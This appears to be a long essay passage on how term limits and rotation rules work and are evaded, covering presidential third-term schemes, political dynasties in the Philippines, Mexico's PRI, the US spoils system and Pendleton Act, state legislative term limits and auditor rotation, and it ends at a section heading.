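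The legal debate is mostly about the word "elected". A former president might run for vice president and take over when the new president resigned, without being elected president a third time. In 2008 the Yale law professor Akhil Amar argued that a president and vice president could swap jobs in this way and hold power for up to sixteen years. The usual objection is that the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone constitutionally ineligible to be president from being vice president. Those who think the loophole exists reply that a two-term president is ineligible only to be *elected* president, and may still hold the office. No court has ruled on the question.

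In March 2025 Trump said he was not joking about a third term and that there were methods for getting one. That October he said he was not allowed to run, and in August and November 2026 he again said the law bars him. Under the survey's rules, this would not count as an attempt. It resembles the case of President Lula of Brazil, who turned down a third term his supporters proposed. Mila Versteeg, the survey's lead author, told the University of Virginia School of Law that evasion is rare in consolidated democracies and that she thought it unlikely in the United States.

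Dixon and Landau are less confident. They accept that the amendment is very hard to change, but argue that this gives a determined president more reason to look for another way around the term limit, such as relying on friendly judges.

### Limits that are harder to evade

A president permanently banned from running again has little to gain by obeying the ban. Leaving means losing power and privileges, and perhaps protection from prosecution, in return for a better reputation at most. Dixon and Landau call this the *end-game problem*. It is the final-term effect, except that the president may be able to stay in office beyond the final term. Parties could force the president out to protect their own future, but in many new democracies the party is little more than the president's campaign organisation.

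The obvious remedy is to make the limit harder to amend, and it sometimes works. Five of the fifteen successful amendments to term limits in Africa between 1990 and 2016 needed little more than the procedure for an ordinary law. Burundi required 80% of the legislature, and President Pierre Nkurunziza's proposal fell one vote short. He then went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled that his first term did not count because parliament had chosen him, not the voters. The court's vice president fled the country and reported that judges had received death threats. Honduras had even stricter protection, with a constitution that made the one-term limit unamendable and removed from office anyone who proposed changing it, but the Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015. A president who cannot amend the constitution may therefore go after the judges instead, which may do more damage.

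Dixon and Landau propose a weaker limit that would make presidents leave after one or two terms but let them run again later. About 15% of presidential systems have such a rule, while 57% ban a president for life after two terms. Chile's presidents serve four years and must then sit out a term. Michelle Bachelet governed from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2014 to 2018. A president who expects to return has less reason to break the rules. During the break, other politicians have time to build their own following, and the former president has to campaign without the advantages of office.

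Those advantages are large. Dixon and Landau cite figures showing that, in African elections between 1992 and 2006, sitting presidents won 93% of the time, while new candidates from the same party won 52%. Even a president's temporary exit could therefore give the opposition a real chance.

The record of these weaker limits is mixed. El Salvador's constitution would have let Bukele return after a break, but he chose not to take one. Vladimir Putin did step down as Russia's president in 2008, but he kept much of his power as prime minister and returned in 2012. Before he reached the limit again, he had the constitution amended in 2020 to restart his term count. Dixon and Landau recognise the risk of "shadow presidents" and would add rules against handing the post to relatives or close associates. They would also offer former presidents attractive non-partisan roles. These measures might persuade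 a president who is unsure whether to leave, but they would probably not stop one who already controls the legislature and the courts.

### Should voters be free to keep a leader?

The main objection to term limits, which Hamilton made, is that they stop a majority from keeping a president it wants, just when that president has become good at the job.

Dixon and Landau answer partly by citing surveys in 34 African countries between 2011 and 2013, in which 75% of people favoured a two-term limit. Voters may like a president and still want the rule. They may also face a coordination problem, because supporters of each party would accept regular turnover but do not want to be the only ones to give up a winning candidate. A limit binds all parties equally. If a president controls the state media or can have opponents arrested, the president's victory is poor evidence of what voters would choose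 in a fair contest.

The objection that term limits restrict democratic choice is weakest in Bolivia, where voters rejected a proposal to let Morales run again and judges then overruled them, citing political rights. It is strongest in Colombia, where Uribe was popular and had won competitive elections, but the court blocked a referendum on whether he could run again. Defenders of that ruling have to argue that a majority should not be able to use an ordinary referendum to let one person make appointments for twelve years. That position is reasonable, but it does restrict democratic choice.

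A compromise that Dixon and Landau discuss would let voters loosen or abolish a limit at any time, but only for future presidents. The sitting president would gain nothing from the change and could not use the powers of the office to win a longer stay. Voters could not keep a particular leader without a break, but they could still decide how long presidents in general may serve. The rule would have blocked Uribe's first extension as well as his second, and Kagame's too. It would need protection from amendment, since a party with enough votes could repeal it first, as Bukele's party did with the requirement for a second legislature.

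## Successors, families and party machines that outlast a term limit

Some presidents leave office on time but try to keep governing through their successors. Governors and legislators do the same through wives and sons, and a party can hold power for decades while its leaders change. In these cases, a term limit removes one person, but the successor inherits most of that person's political ties.

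### Successors chosen to obey

Versteeg and colleagues call this the *faithful agent* approach. Most presidents endorse a successor, so the survey counts an endorsement as evasion only when people in the country widely regard the successor as easy to control, for example because of inexperience or a family tie. The survey's table lists six attempts since 2000 and its text mentions five, but both give two successes, in Russia and Azerbaijan.

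Azerbaijan is a weak example of a president controlling his successor. Heydar Aliyev was already seriously ill when his son Ilham won a fraudulent election in October 2003, and Heydar died that December. Ilham kept the family in power, abolishing the term limit in 2009 and later making his wife vice president, but his father had hardly any time to direct him. Vladimir Putin is therefore the only president in the survey who clearly governed through a successor.

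Russia's constitution barred Putin from a third consecutive term, so in 2008 he backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became his prime minister. Medvedev had the legal power to dismiss him, but Putin was very popular and led the party that held more than two-thirds of the lower house. Observers concluded from the handling of that year's war in Georgia and the financial crisis that Putin was still in charge. Medvedev signed an amendment lengthening future presidential terms from four years to six, and Putin returned to the presidency in 2012 for the first six-year term.

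Versteeg and colleagues attribute Putin's success to a loyal agent and a constitution that let him return after one term away. The possibility of return probably helped keep the agent loyal, since everyone in Moscow knew that Putin might be president again in four years. The weaker limits that Dixon and Landau favour also allow a return, so they too give a stand-in a reason to stay obedient.

The failed attempts in Kenya, Zimbabwe and Guatemala all ended before the chosen successor took office. Daniel arap Moi had governed Kenya since 1978 and reached his term limit in 2002. He picked Uhuru Kenyatta, the inexperienced son of a former president, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of the ruling party had wanted the job. They left and joined the opposition behind a single candidate, Mwai Kibaki, who won. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe chose his wife Grace, which turned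 his party against him and led to his removal.

A successor may turn on the patron after taking office. Rafael Correa of Ecuador stepped down in 2017 after ten years and backed Lenín Moreno, his former vice president. Correa's allies had already amended the constitution so that he could run again in 2021. Within months of taking office, Moreno stripped Jorge Glas, a close ally of Correa, of his duties as vice president. In February 2018 Moreno held a referendum in which about 64% of voters restored the two-term limit, which blocked Correa's return.

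José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola prepared more carefully. Shortly before he retired in 2017, parliament restricted the next president's power to dismiss the heads of the army, the police and the intelligence services, and dos Santos stayed on as leader of the ruling party. His successor, João Lourenço, still replaced the police chief and the head of military intelligence within two months. He also dismissed dos Santos's daughter from the state oil company and his son from the sovereign wealth fund, and became party leader in 2018.

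Moreno and Lourenço were experienced politicians, so the survey's definition would probably exclude them even if they had stayed loyal. The survey's low success rate therefore applies only to the most obvious puppets and is weak evidence of how often ordinary protégés obey.

The patron faces what economists call a *principal–agent problem*, because he relies on someone whose aims differ from his and whose conduct is hard to control. He can choose somebody else before the handover, but afterwards the successor appoints the ministers and generals, and the patron has little leverage beyond the successor's gratitude and any other post he has kept. The successor also has good reasons to break away. Officials who owe their careers to the old president are a threat to the new one, and he can give their jobs to new supporters. Investigating an unpopular predecessor's circle can also win votes.

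A patron who wants to avoid this can pick someone weak, but a weak candidate may lose the election or offend more senior colleagues, as Kenyatta did. A strong candidate can win, but then needs the patron less. Human ambition therefore makes term limits somewhat more effective. It would not do so if the successor had no aims of its own, as might be true of an AI model trained by its predecessor.

### Political families in the Philippines

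Relatives share a name and an interest in the family's future, so they should be less likely to defect. Guatemala's constitution bars a president's close relatives, by blood or marriage, from running for the presidency. In 2011 President Álvaro Colom and his wife, Sandra Torres, announced that they were divorcing and she would run to succeed him. According to Versteeg and colleagues, the Supreme Court barred her because the divorce was plainly a way around the ban.

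The Philippines has term limits but had no ban on political dynasties in force during the period for which there is good evidence. After the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, the 1987 constitution limited members of the House of Representatives, governors and other local officials to three consecutive three-year terms. They could run for a different office immediately, or for the same one after sitting out a term. The constitution also required the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law". Querubin (2013) points out in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* that Congress, where dynasties were strong, had never passed a definition.

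Querubin collected the names and votes of every candidate for the House and for governor from 1946 to 2007, nearly 7,000 people, and traced their families by surname within each province. This would not work well in most countries, because unrelated people often share a surname. But in 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, drew up a list of 61,000 surnames, and local officials gave a different one to each head of a family. Two politicians in a province with the same surname are therefore probably related, though some matches will be wrong.

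To estimate the effect of the limit, Querubin compared politicians in their third consecutive term, who had to leave after 1987, with those in their second, who did not. Third-term politicians may be more or less likely to stay in office for other reasons, such as age or popularity. Querubin therefore measured the difference between the two groups in 1946–1972, when there was no limit, and subtracted it from the difference after 1987. The remainder is the estimated effect of the limit:

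| Who holds office afterwards | House members | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, in the same office next term | −56* | −64* |
| The same person, in any of three top offices next term | −47* | −23 |
| The person or a relative, in the same office next term | −25* | −36 |
| The person or a relative, in any of three top offices next term | −15 | −5 |
| The person or a relative, in any of three top offices at any later time | +1 | −5 |

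The figures are percentage-point changes in probability, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant. The three top offices are House seat, Senate seat and governorship.

The limit removed individuals, as the law required, but it did much less to remove their families. Over the long run, it had no detectable effect on whether a family held high office again. The short-run result is less certain for House members than for governors. The House estimate is a fall of 15 points, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 33 points. Terms were also longer before 1972, so Querubin ran a second comparison that matched years served more closely. It showed a clear drop of 34 points for House families, although the comparison group had to include first-term members, who may differ in other ways. On the other hand, the data leave out mayors and vice-governors, posts that many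 politicians moved into when their terms ran out.

Families used several methods:

- *Keeping the seat warm.* Antonio Cuenco of Cebu City reached his limit in the House in 1998. His wife Nancy held the seat for one term, and he then returned for another nine years.
- *Swapping.* In Camiguin province, Pedro Romualdo moved from the House to the governorship in 1998 and his son Jurdin took his seat. Both reached their limits in 2007 and exchanged offices.
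- *Expanding.* The Zubiri family of Bukidnon held one of these offices in 1988. By 2007 the father was governor, one son was in the House and another was in the Senate.

The Marcos family also traded posts. In 2007 Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who became president in 2022, passed the governorship of Ilocos Norte to a cousin and took over his sister Imee's seat in the House.

The term limit may have strengthened the Zubiri family by giving them a reason to bring in more relatives and compete for more offices. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) found a similar pattern among mayors. Term limits greatly increased the number of women who ran and won, but the entire increase came from female relatives of term-limited incumbents.

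The limits may also have protected politicians in their early terms. Before 1972, 24% of new House members went on to a third consecutive term, compared with 48% after 1987. Among governors the share rose from 10% to 41%. No House race went uncontested in the earlier period, while 63 did in the later one. Querubin attributes this to strong challengers preferring to wait a few years for an open seat rather than run against an incumbent. Candidates from political families became more common in races for open seats but not in House races against incumbents, which supports this explanation. Television and new funds for local projects could also have helped incumbents, so the limits are probably only part of the reason.

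Repealing the limits might not weaken the dynasties. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Lifting term limits won't end political dynasties* reports that 81% of governors and 78% of House members elected between 2007 and 2016 came from powerful clans. In it, the economist Ronald Mendoza argues that removing the limits would secure the largest families' hold on power, and that the country instead needs stronger parties and rules on dynasties. Earlier work by Querubin supports the idea that holding office itself helps families build dynasties. People who narrowly won their first race were four times as likely to have relatives in office later as people who narrowly lost.

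### Mexico's ruling party

A party can replace its leader at every election and still keep control. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which used other names in its early years, held the Mexican presidency from 1929 to 2000. Each of its presidents served a single term, which lasted six years from 1934 onwards, and could never hold the office again.

The party's founder, Plutarco Elías Calles, dominated the three presidents who followed him. He also backed the next, Lázaro Cárdenas, but Cárdenas removed Calles's allies from the government and the army and sent him into exile in 1936. After that, each president by custom held great power for six years, chose the party's next candidate and then withdrew. Mexicans called the choice the *dedazo*, from the word for finger.

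The single term did prevent another Porfirio Díaz, whose decades in power had ended in revolution in 1911. But it strengthened the party's hold over its members. From 1933 legislators and mayors could not serve consecutive terms either, so an ambitious politician needed a new post every few years. Because the party leadership decided who got one, pleasing voters did little for a career. Regular vacancies also gave the losers in each round a reason to stay loyal and wait for the next.

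The PRI lost the presidency only after electoral reforms in the 1990s ended the government's role in running elections. The term limit had been in force throughout, but the ten presidents who followed Cárdenas all came from the same party.

### Rotation and the spoils system

Andrew Jackson, elected U.S. president in 1828, wanted to apply rotation to appointed officials as well. In his *First Message to Congress* (1829), he argued that people who hold office for long come to see it as "a species of property" and tolerate conduct that would shock a newcomer. He believed that any intelligent person could learn the duties of office, and that the country lost more from long service than it gained from experience. He asked Congress to extend a law that limited certain appointments to four years, and added that removal wronged no one because nobody had a right to a government job. According to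 Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, he cleared more than 900 posts on taking office, about a tenth of all federal appointments.

Jackson's argument describes the tenure effect fairly, but it leaves out who would choose the replacements. In practice, the winning party chose them. Under what became known as the *spoils system*, it gave jobs to its supporters, who in return campaigned for it and paid it part of their salaries as *assessments*. Frequent turnover gave the party more jobs to hand out, and the party organisations that supplied the clerks grew rich and powerful.

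Work at public offices suffered. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) describes an 1877 investigation of the New York customs house that found clerks with no duties at all and estimated that error and fraud cost up to 40% of the revenue. At the city's post office, a new postmaster found bags of undelivered mail lying around the building.

In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The killing strengthened reformers' case against patronage, but Republicans also had a partisan reason to support reform. The Democrats had won the House in 1882, and Republicans expected to lose the presidency in 1884. A law against political dismissals would protect Republicans in government jobs. Congress passed such a law, the Pendleton Act, and President Chester Arthur signed it in January 1883.

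The Act required competitive exams for about 10% of federal jobs at first, including those in customs districts and post offices with at least 50 employees. The appointing officer chose from the top four candidates. The Act also banned political assessments throughout the federal service. Managers could no longer fire officials for refusing to pay or campaign, but officials did not gain permanent tenure.

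### What the Pendleton Act changed

The Act reached some offices before others, so economists can compare them. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) follows post offices in 2,319 cities. The Act covered 23 large cities in 1883 and another 556 ten years later. Clerks on the mail trains recorded each office's sorting errors. These clerks worked for a different branch of the service, so the offices could not hide their mistakes.

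Errors fell by 15–20% in the reformed offices compared with the others. In the cities with home delivery, mail handled per carrier rose by 8–10%. The size of the workforce and the background of new staff barely changed, so far as the personnel and census records show. Five years after the reform, party appointees still made up half the workers in an average reformed office. The main change was that fewer workers lost their jobs around presidential elections, and performance improved most in election years.

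Jackson seems to have been wrong about the value of experience in sorting mail, though the gain could also have come from better morale or less time spent campaigning. The result doesn't show that every kind of rotation is harmful, because the spoils system rotated staff in about the most damaging way, replacing them all at once, for political reasons, with party workers.

Aneja and Xu also report suggestive evidence that local party machines weakened in reformed cities. Newspapers of the time often depended on local party backing, and in these cities partisan papers declined while independent ones gained readers. Moreira and Pérez cite similar evidence from research on later state and local reforms, which reduced incumbents' chances of re-election.

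The results in the customs service were less encouraging, because the districts that the Act covered collected no more revenue for each dollar they spent. Moreira and Pérez compared these eleven districts with smaller ones that the Act did not cover. Two-year turnover did fall by 27%, mostly because fewer people lost their jobs when the presidency changed parties. New staff in posts filled by exam were also 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work.

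Moreira and Pérez think gaps in the Act are part of the explanation. It exempted jobs paying less than $900 a year, and the share of staff in such jobs nearly doubled in the reformed districts. It also let politicians choose the collector, who ran the district. In the post offices, by contrast, the exams applied to all clerks and carriers. Eleven districts are also too few to detect a modest improvement, and Aneja and Xu note that the customs data are consistent with a gain as large as the one they found.

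*The Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, describes how members of Congress kept trying to get around the rules protecting federal workers. They pressed these workers, under threat of dismissal, to do party work, and pressed presidents to move protected posts back into the spoils system.

### When the network leaves too

A new officeholder is most likely to displace the old network after winning without its help. Kibaki's victory in Kenya and the PRI's defeat in Mexico both required an opposition that could win and an election that the government could not fix. A successor from inside the network can also break it up, as Lourenço did, if they have full control over appointments and a reason to use it. But that successor may then use appointments to build a new network, and Jackson's removals show how a party newly in power can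 do the same on a large scale.

The network also has to lose the resources that hold it together. Querubin argues that term limits left Philippine political families with their land, their access to state money and jobs, and in some places their use of violence, so they could adapt to almost any rule about who held which post. The Pendleton Act, by contrast, left most of the people where they were but took away some of the jobs and money that tied them to the party. The customs service shows that this may achieve little if the party can still fill the lower-paid posts and choose the person in charge.

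Rules on succession can also help. A ban on relatives succeeding an incumbent closes the easiest way around a term limit, provided that a court will enforce it against couples who arrange a sham divorce. A limit that counts service in several offices together would stop families like the Romualdos from swapping offices. But it is hard to get legislators to pass rules that would end their own families' careers. The Republicans of 1883 gave up the spoils system when they expected the other party to control it next, and a dynasty that is confident of winning does not have that incentive.

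## US state legislatures with term limits

Sixteen American states now have term limits for their legislators. These limits can replace more than half the members of a legislature at a single election, whereas a limit on a president or a mayor replaces one person at a time. The agency officials, legislative staff and lobbyists who deal with the members stay on. Governors and executive agencies appear to have gained most from the limits, while lobbyists have gained in some ways and lost in others.

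### The rules in sixteen states

*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that newcomers made up more than half of an average legislature in the 1930s but less than a quarter in the 1980s. Reformers argued that career politicians had taken over and lost touch with the public. In the 1990s more than twenty states adopted limits, mostly by popular vote. According to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*, courts struck down the limits in four states and legislatures overturned them in two. The remaining limits cover 28% of all state legislative seats.

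A lifetime limit bars members who have served the maximum from ever returning to that chamber, while a consecutive limit lets them run again after a break.

- *Lifetime limits:* California, Michigan, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota and Oklahoma.
- *Consecutive limits:* Arizona, Arkansas, Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Maine, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio and South Dakota.

When Niemi and Rulison wrote, limits ranged from six to twelve years, and the most common was eight years in each chamber. California and Michigan began with one of the strictest rules, a lifetime maximum of six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. After the 1998 election, 60% of Michigan's House members were new.

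### Who gains influence?

Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared answers from states with and without term limits (*The effects of term limits on state legislatures*). In states with limits, governors and agencies had more power over legislation, while majority party leaders and committee chairs had less. Carey, Niemi and Powell had also found power moving from party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff, in an earlier survey (*Term Limits in State Legislatures*).

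The evidence on staff and lobbyists is weaker. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, student notes on a 2003 version of the 50-state survey, records no clear change for legislative staff, interest groups or agency officials. But the published version lists agency officials among those who gained, so the result for them may depend on the details of the analysis.

Only about 40% of the legislators replied, and their answers were impressions of who had power. States that already had strong governors may also have been more likely to adopt limits. Niemi and Rulison cite other surveys that partly address these objections, because staff, lobbyists and reporters described how their legislature had changed over ten years. These observers also reported that governors and civil servants had more influence in states with limits.

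Carey and colleagues found what they call a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told his voters that he owed them his judgement, not his obedience. Legislators under term limits said they cared less about the demands of their districts and more about concerns such as the needs of the whole state. Their behaviour partly supports this. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven states secured less state money for their districts when they could not run again. But Niemi and Rulison quote a later study that concluded that members under limits also spent less time on statewide needs and knew less about the issues.

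### California's budget

California's governor proposes a budget each January, and the legislature can rewrite it. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) measured how much the legislature changed the governor's proposals, rather than relying on impressions of who has power. They compared three areas of spending line by line in two budgets from before the limits and two from after, matching the years so that the governor's party and the state of the economy were roughly similar. The table gives the legislature's changes as a share of final spending.

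| Area | Democratic governor, 1980–81 (before) | Democratic governor, 2000–01 (after) | Republican governor, 1987–88 (before) | Republican governor, 1997–98 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| **All three** | **19.5%** | **8.4%** | **14.4%** | **6.8%** |

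Overall, the legislature changed about half as much of the budget as before. Cain and Kousser conclude that limits greatly reduced its budget power, but the entire decline in changes came from health care. Changes to higher education stayed about the same size, and changes to business services, a much smaller area, grew. Four budgets from one state are thin evidence on their own, but Kousser had found the same decline in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, while legislatures gained power over the budget in Illinois and New Mexico, which have no limits.

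Oversight of state agencies also weakened. California's legislature attached an average of 199 requests for information to each budget in the late 1980s, and about 120 after voters approved term limits in 1990. This decline began before the limits first forced members out in 1996, so inexperience cannot explain its start. Veterans who knew their careers would soon end may have lost interest in checking on agencies. The same ballot measure cut the legislature's budget, and most of the cuts fell on its expert, non-partisan staff. California's experience therefore shows the combined effect of term limits and staff cuts.

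New members did learn to use some of the tools. The number of audits they ordered recovered in the late 1990s, although the audits covered fewer departments than before. In 2000, committees in both chambers investigated the state's insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush, who then resigned. Insurers had given money to his campaign after his department decided not to fine them over earthquake claims, and had paid for a foundation that ran advertisements featuring him. Cain and Kousser think the investigation depended on a few skilled legislators whom term limits would soon remove.

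### Thirteen years of interviews in Michigan

*Implementing Term Limits*, by Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, draws on 460 interviews over thirteen years in Michigan. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018) summarises the research. Before term limits, legislators relied more on local officials to tell them how a bill would affect their communities. Afterwards, they got much of their information and guidance from interest groups, including those that had recruited them to run.

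The legislature also lost influence to the executive branch. A newspaper summary of the first twelve years, reposted as *term limits* (2010), reports that legislators and agency heads had less contact, oversight became less effective and committee chairs lost power. In a separate survey across states, agency heads in states with term limits reported about as much contact with legislators as those elsewhere, but significantly fewer requests for information. Both sources suggest weaker oversight, but they differ on whether overall contact between legislators and agencies is lower under term limits.

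In the interviews, legislators described where they turned for advice, which shows more clearly than the 50-state survey how lobbyists might gain. But Michigan had the shortest and strictest limits in the country, and interviews from one state cannot show how much would have changed without them. Legislators in a state with a twelve-year limit have more time to find their own sources.

### Are newcomers less tied to old interests?

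Supporters of limits say that long service makes legislators dependent on lobbyists, so newcomers should be more independent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that career legislators, their staff, bureaucrats and lobbyists typically start and fund the campaigns to repeal limits. If lobbyists gained from inexperienced legislators, they would have little reason to support repeal.

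Some evidence supports the reformers' view. Strickland and Crosson (2022) argue in *K Street on main* that lobbyists build lasting relationships with lawmakers where turnover is low. *Multi-client lobbying*, in which one lobbyist represents several interests in the same session, is less common in legislatures with term limits. These lobbyists presumably sell their contacts as much as their knowledge of any one industry, and contacts lose value when legislators leave. Niemi and Rulison also report that new members distrust lobbyists more, and that lobbyists have to work harder to make their case.

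But new members rely more on lobbyists for information about policy. Term limits therefore weaken lobbyists who depend on old friendships and help organisations that can supply facts and arguments to members who have no time to find their own. Established lobbyists might well pay for a repeal campaign even if organised interests as a whole had gained from the limits. Where interest groups recruit the candidates, as in Michigan, new members may also arrive with ties to those groups, as the Lake Charles inspectors did with the oil companies.

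Term limits have not replaced career politicians with ordinary citizens. Niemi and Rulison found that new members in states with limits had at least as much experience in elected office as new members in other states, and were more likely to run for another post. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. The Cato Institute's *Assessing the Term Limits Experiment* credits limits with making elections more competitive, but studies of Michigan and California found no significant increase in competition. Strong challengers may wait for the seat to open, as Querubin thinks they did in the Philippines.

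Term limits opened seats to the party out of power. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* (2025) finds that they reversed majorities in some legislatures, mostly to the benefit of Republicans.

### Less work in the final term

Legislators do less visible work in their last permitted term. Records from 14 states, covering about 6,200 legislators and 780,000 bills, make it possible to compare each legislator's final term with the same person's earlier terms. Colleagues in the same chamber who can still run again serve as the baseline, so a quiet session for everyone does not look like a loss of effort. This avoids a problem with the research on governors, where those in a final term had also survived more elections. In their final term, legislators

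- missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with 10% for the others;
- introduced about 6% fewer bills;
- had about 8% less committee responsibility, on a scale that gives one point for each membership, two for a vice-chair and three for a chair.

An index that combines all three falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not large. Legislators near the limit are also more senior than their colleagues, which could affect how much they do, but the fall is even larger when they are compared with equally senior legislators in New York and Texas, which have no limits. The fall is also larger under lifetime limits, which is consistent with the prospect of re-election keeping legislators working.

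Some of the lost committee work may be due to party leaders, who can give the best posts to members who face another election. Legislators may also spend the time helping constituents in ways that aren't recorded. Still, the effect applies to many members at once. If everyone in a chamber with a three-term limit served the maximum, a third of the members would be new and another third would be in their final term.

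### Polarisation

The same records show no systematic change in how liberally or conservatively legislators voted in their final term, so if limits drive the parties apart, they must do so in some other way. Olson and Rogowski (2019), in *Legislative Term Limits and Polarization*, examined votes from 1993 to 2016 and found that limits increased polarisation. They think a shorter career makes legislators more dependent on their party. This can be true even though individual party leaders lose power because limits force them out too.

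*Legislative Term Limits and Ideological Representation* (Olson, 2025) compares the voting records of Democrats and Republicans who narrowly won their districts. These legislators represent similar voters, so a large gap between their records means that at least one of them is far from the middle of the district. The gap was more than 0.2 points wider where term limits were in force, on a scale that puts the typical Democrat at −0.84 and the typical Republican at 0.77. Olson also found a wider gap when comparing the same districts over time, though one of the checks was not statistically significant. Olson warns that states with limits may have polarised faster for other reasons.

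Each legislator has one score for a whole career, so the result mainly concerns who gets elected, not how they change in office. That result conflicts with the 2002 survey, in which Carey and colleagues found almost no difference in the ideology of the people elected. Cain and Kousser also found no polarising effect in California, where members first elected in 1996 were no more extreme than those first elected in 1986. Olson's evidence deserves more weight because it runs to 2016, while both earlier studies came soon after the limits took effect.

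### Power moves to people who stay

An official who has run a programme for twenty years knows far more about it than a legislator who arrived last January. The official can also delay until the legislator leaves. A California Senate committee chair, quoted by Cain and Kousser, said the agencies know "they can wait us out". Turnover in an elected office can therefore shift power to unelected officials who stay, whom voters cannot directly remove.

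Governors also gained influence, even though nearly three-quarters of states limit their terms too, so long service is not the only advantage that matters. A new governor takes over a large staff and a budget office, while new legislators share a much smaller staff. An institution that replaces its overseers on a schedule can partly make up for this by giving them expert staff of their own. California cut its legislature's expert staff just when legislators were about to need more help. Training may help less, since Cain and Kousser found that California's programme for new members did not help them pass more bills.

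Several states have given members more time in one chamber. California and Arkansas let them spend all their permitted years in the same house. Michigan's voters did the same in 2022, replacing the old limits with a total of 12 years in any combination of chambers. Former legislators had suggested this change more often than any other, according to the Ford School's *Former Michigan legislators overwhelmingly favor reforming or abolishing term limits*. According to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2025), the legislatures of Nebraska and North Dakota put changes to their limits on the November 2026 ballot, and Nebraska's measure would raise the maximum from eight consecutive years to twelve.

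Shorter limits bring in many more newcomers. In a house with two-year terms where everyone serves the maximum, a third of the members are new after each election under a six-year limit, compared with a sixth under a twelve-year limit.

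## Auditors who must be replaced

Publicly traded companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts every year, so that investors don't have to take the managers' word for them. But the company pays for the audit, and its managers have a large say in who does it. Many countries therefore limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. Some limit only the partner who leads the audit, while others limit the whole firm. Evidence from Italy favours changing the partner, but there is little evidence that requiring a change of firm as well makes accounts more reliable.

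An auditor spends a lot of time learning about a new client and recovers the cost in later years. By then the client is profitable for the auditor, who may lose it by objecting to its accounts. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) gives this as the reason auditors may yield to pressure from managers. Audit firms also sell tax advice and consulting, which gives them more to lose. In *Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque* (2025), the EU's commissioner for financial services said that firms auditing listed companies, banks and insurers earn, on average, 67% of their revenue from non-audit work. EU law bans them from selling some of these services to the companies they audit and caps the fees for the rest.

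Long service can also make an honest auditor less effective, through predictability as well as friendship with the client. If an auditor tests the same things every year, managers can learn where to hide a misstatement.

When only the lead partner changes, the audit team, its methods and its files mostly stay, so little knowledge is lost. But the new partner often comes from the old one's team, and the firm still wants to keep the client. A new firm brings new people and has no reason to protect its predecessor's reputation, but it has to learn the client's business from the beginning.

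### The rules in America and Europe

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires a new lead audit partner every five years. Congress passed the act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, later considered making companies change audit firms too. According to Tysiac's *EU member states approve mandatory audit firm rotation*, the House of Representatives voted against this in July 2013 with bipartisan support, and the board dropped the idea.

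After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU adopted Regulation 537/2014, which makes listed companies, banks and insurers change audit firms after ten years. National governments can set a shorter limit, or let a company keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it puts the work out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm cannot return for four years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) reports that the Netherlands chose not to allow the extensions.

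| | Limit for lead partner | Limit for audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years | None |
| EU default | 7 years | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 |
| Netherlands | 5 years | 10 years |
| Italy | 7 years (6 until 2013) | 9 years |

An early version of the EU rule would have limited an audit firm's tenure to six years. A company that can keep the same firm for two decades by holding a tender is under much less pressure to switch, since the incumbent may win.

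### What counts as a good audit?

Investors can rarely tell whether an audit was good. If the auditor approves the accounts, they may be accurate or the auditor may have missed a fraud. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, most commonly *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale in December that the customer will pay for in February. Managers can inflate profit by counting doubtful sales, and a strict auditor should stop them.

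The simplest measure that Horton and colleagues use is

|WCₜ − WCₜ₋₁ × (Sₜ / Sₜ₋₁)|

where S is sales and WC is working capital, meaning short-term assets other than cash and investments, minus short-term liabilities other than debt. The formula assumes that working capital should grow in line with sales. Suppose a company had €20 million of working capital last year and its sales then grew by 10%. The formula predicts €22 million this year, so if the company reports €27 million, the abnormal part is €5 million. (The researchers scale working capital by total assets, so that they can compare large and small companies.) That €5 million might be manipulation, or the company might have stocked up for a busy spring.

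Some researchers study what auditors write in their reports, and others count *restatements*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A rise in restatements could mean that auditors are making more mistakes or catching more old ones. Regulators can inspect an auditor's files and judge the work directly. Accountancy Europe's *Audit policy update* (2026) reports that regulators found at least one problem in 35% of the listed-company audits they inspected, compared with 34% in the previous survey. Those inspections cover countries with and without mandatory firm rotation, so the combined figure cannot show whether rotation helps.

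### New partners and new firms

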